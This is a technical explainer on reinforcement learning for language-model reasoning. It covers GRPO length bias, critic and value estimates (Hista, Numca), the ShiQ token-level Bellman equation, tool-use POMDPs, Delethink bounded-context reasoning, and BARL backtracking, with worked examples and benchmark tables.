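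Even credit is therefore correct on average. Samineni and colleagues object that it ignores the expected return from each intermediate state, but when the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the observed return after every token is that final reward. Even credit is less precise than the change in value, though. In the example, the credit for starting with 5 has a standard deviation of 0.3, while the change in value is the same every time. In a response of several thousand tokens, most of the credit each token gets is noise from the other tokens.

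Dividing by $L_i$ in GRPO, by contrast, changes the average update. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the response has 100 tokens but only −0.0025 when it has 400, so training penalises long wrong responses less per token. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones. In the Countdown experiments, wrong responses became much longer during training with GRPO, while correct ones grew only slightly. Fine-tuning on correct responses alone did not have this effect.

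Samineni and colleagues conclude that longer responses come from this bias and do not indicate better reasoning. They have good evidence for this in the wrong responses on Countdown. However, neither of the two assumptions requires dividing by length, and Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant they cite, omits it. The experiments with bounded states below also show that a larger thinking budget improves accuracy on harder mathematics.

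### Estimating the value of a token

If spreading credit evenly across a response is right on average but noisy, better estimates of the values within the response should help somewhat. PPO, an older method than GRPO, trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate these values by predicting the final reward from each prefix.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, tested how accurately a critic predicts the reward of a partly written response. They took prefixes from the middle of responses, had the model complete each one 20 times, and used the average reward as the reference value. The critic's predictions stayed very close to the average reward of all responses to the same prompt, which is the baseline GRPO uses. This supports part of Samineni and colleagues' case, since even a method with token-level values can end up treating a response as a unit. In their own tests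 on larger models, PPO and GRPO differed by at most half a point.

Chen and colleagues propose two replacements for the critic. *Numca* groups mathematical responses by the numbers that have appeared in them so far and averages the final rewards in each group. *Hista* compares the network's internal representations of different prefixes and averages the rewards of the most similar ones. In feature-map terms, Numca is a map φ that assigns the same state to some histories that the full-text state distinguishes. The table shows each estimate's mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1, for a 3-billion-parameter model and 40 sampled responses.

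| Estimate | Number-heavy mathematics | General mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Numca | **0.132** | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | **0.145** | **0.173** | **0.119** |

Sampling noise alone would give the group average an error of at most about 0.11, so the values inside a response really differ from that average. Numca helps mainly where numbers are frequent.

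The gains in training are smaller. Chen and colleagues added Hista to three successors of GRPO and compared average scores on mathematics benchmarks in 14 settings. The average rose in 12 settings and fell in two, with changes between −0.4 and +2.3 points. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed. This is roughly what we would expect if spreading credit evenly is noisy but unbiased.

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, return to the Bellman equation instead. They include the penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength β, which softens the maximum into a logarithm of a sum:

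$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \ln \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(s')(a') \, e^{q(s',a')/\beta}$$

The second term is zero when the response ends. The best policy multiplies each token's reference probability by $e^{q(s,a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the model from the example is the reference and β is 0.5. Then starting with 5 has $q = 0.955$ and starting with 6 has $q = 0$. The best policy picks 5 with probability 0.964 and then 6 with probability 0.985, so it answers correctly with probability 0.95. The response-level calculation multiplies the reference model's 0.72 probability of a correct answer by $e^2$, which gives 5.32, and leaves the other 0.28 unchanged. The total is 5.60, so the probability of a correct answer is again 0.95. Both MDPs therefore have the same best policy with the penalty included.

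The token-level equation, however, makes it possible to train with rewards that arrive in the middle of a response, and on responses that another model wrote. ShiQ also adds up rewards over many steps. Otherwise the final reward would move back by only one token per update, and would take 1,000 updates to reach the first token of a 1,000-token response.

Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on a 5-by-5 grid against two methods that score whole trajectories. When the only reward was 7 in the far corner, all three learned to reach it. When the reward was split into 4 at an intermediate square and 3 in the corner, only ShiQ consistently collected both. In single-turn conversations with a 7-billion-parameter model, ShiQ did about as well as the better of the two whole-trajectory methods. Its advantage appears when rewards arrive along the way, which suggests that the single reward at the end does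 more than the state definition to make writing resemble a bandit problem.

According to Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey, nearly all methods for language models still wait for the final reward rather than using estimates of later values.

### When a tool replies

When a language model uses a tool, such as by querying a database or running a program, the tool's output is added to the prefix. If the tool is a calculator, the model's tokens still determine the transcript. Other tools can return different outputs for the same query, and those outputs may depend on things the model cannot see.

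Suppose a model has to order a spare part that is in warehouse A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in warehouse B. If it orders from A immediately, it succeeds 60% of the time. It can also query a stock database first, which is right 90% of the time because some entries are out of date. If it then orders from the warehouse listed there, it succeeds 90% of the time.

The part's true location is a hidden state and the database's reply is an observation, so this is a POMDP. It is also an MDP if the state is the full text. After the query, the next text is "A" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 and "B" with probability 0.42. The transition function is now random but still memoryless.

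The simple response-level version no longer works, because a model that wrote its whole response at once would have to name a warehouse before the reply arrived, and could succeed at most 60% of the time. The modeller could instead treat an entire plan, with an order for every possible reply, as one action. But such a plan is a policy, and running it once shows only what happens after the reply that was actually received.

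Credit also becomes noisier. If the database entry is out of date and the order fails, spreading credit evenly gives −0.9 to every token the model wrote, including the query, although each was the best choice available. The failure came from the database's reply, which is not one of the model's actions. Chen and colleagues expect better credit assignment to be especially valuable for models that use tools, because their transcripts are long and take many resources to generate, but they did not test this.

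Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which models call functions over several turns of conversation. It scores a call by its outcome, so a call with perfect syntax can still fail. ShiQ, which used the reward for each turn, achieved higher reward than multi-turn versions of the two whole-trajectory methods. The comparison used only recorded data, so it doesn't show how well ShiQ would do if the model explored the tools itself during training.

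### Keeping only part of the text

Using the whole text as the state takes a lot of computation. Most language models use *attention*, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, changed the environment to limit how much the model has to read at once. In their method, Delethink, the model reasons in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. At the end of a chunk, the environment keeps only the prompt, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continues from there. With five chunks, the model can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens without reading more than the prompt and about 8,000 tokens at any point.

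Despite the name, the usual environment is already memoryless, as Aghajohari and colleagues note. Delethink makes the state *bounded*. This bounded state resembles a window of the last $k$ steps, which failed for the machine with idle days, but a language model can write in its own window. If the operator of that machine wrote the current count in a log every day, the last day's entry would always be enough. Similarly, a model can repeat an intermediate result near the end of a chunk so that it isn't deleted with the earlier text.

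A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with Delethink matched or exceeded the same model trained in the usual way on three sets of competition problems. Both versions were trained on competition mathematics with a limit of 24,000 tokens. A model trained in the usual way with only 8,000 tokens scored 5.5 points lower than the Delethink model, so the extra reasoning was useful. When given more tokens than in training, the Delethink model kept gaining accuracy up to 128,000 tokens, while the model trained in the usual way levelled off near its training limit.

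The amount of computation Delethink saves depends on the length of the reasoning. At 24,000 tokens, a training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 249 without. For an average of about 96,000 tokens, the paper estimates that training would take 7 months on one H100 graphics processor instead of 27. Below about 32,000 tokens, Delethink can need more computation, because the model reads the retained tokens again after each deletion.

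Smaller states reduced accuracy, slightly with chunks of 4,000 tokens and more with chunks of 2,000, although the model still improved on its starting point. Crosswords are also hard for models without Delethink training, because a solver needs the words it has already found and the deletion may remove them.

Many models do surprisingly well with Delethink without being trained for it. On a set of graduate-level science problems, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 161 correctly with Delethink and 159 without it. Models often seem to restate what they need as they go along. This result shows that the model could still find the answer without the deleted text, not that the text was irrelevant to the next token.

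The limit on the number of chunks makes the state slightly incomplete. The best action near a deadline can depend on the time left, as it does for the operator who has to return a machine after 30 days, but the retained text need not show how many chunks remain. Aghajohari and colleagues found that an untrained model with 4,000-token chunks kept reasoning for longer. They suspect a similar cause, with each reset making it look as if plenty of room was left.

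Another way to bound the state is to have the model write a summary and continue from only that summary. InftyThink trained models to do this on a specially prepared dataset, and the later *InftyThink+* (2026) adds reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding second attempts

Reasoning models often abandon one approach and try another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask in *Beyond Markovian* why training should produce this behaviour. If a model has learned the right answer to every training prompt, the best policy is to give that answer immediately. They prove that a deterministic policy without backtracking is optimal when the MDP is known.

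In an experiment that supports this, a model trained with GRPO, with its responses limited to 32 tokens, learned to skip the reasoning and give only the answer. It reached the same training accuracy as a model allowed 1,024 tokens but did much worse on new problems, presumably because it had memorised the training answers.

Their alternative is to treat the right answer as uncertain during training, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Suppose there are four equally likely answers, and the model gets feedback after each attempt on whether it was right. A policy that rules out each failed answer always succeeds eventually, while one that cannot use the feedback succeeds with probability 1/4. This advantage grows in proportion to the number of candidate answers, which grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to reach an answer.

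This comparison depends on what the state contains. Zhang and colleagues treat a model that backtracks as returning to its earlier state, so a memoryless policy cannot tell what it has already tried. But if the state is the whole text, it still contains the failed attempts, and a memoryless policy can avoid them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the state could be the text, but reply that the text still lacks the rewards for those attempts. In a mathematics test, however, nobody tells the model whether an attempt was right, so the proof does not show how much this training would help there.

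The BARL method samples five responses to each training prompt and treats the answer in each as a hypothesis. It weights each hypothesis by the probability the model assigns to that answer, and lowers the weight if the rewards so far differ from those the hypothesis predicts. It then credits each reasoning step with its weighted average value across the hypotheses.

The first experiment with BARL used a toy task in which the model had to repeat a given symbol three times in a row. Training used the symbols 0 and 1, and the test used 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the two training solutions and failed the test, while BARL learned to try new triplets until one worked. The test favours BARL, because BARL's training also gave credit for trying the triplet 222.

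The mathematics results are a fairer comparison. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks. The "progress" method is ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra reward for each step that makes the right answer more likely.

| Model | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | **60.3** |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | **65.1** |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | **59.3** |

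On the two Qwen models, more than half of the improvement over GRPO comes from rewarding progress, and the hypotheses add another 0.6 or 0.7 points. BARL also needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO to solve problems when the model could make several attempts, but not because it backtracked more often. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model used more phrases that suggest second thoughts than the BARL version, but solved far fewer problems.
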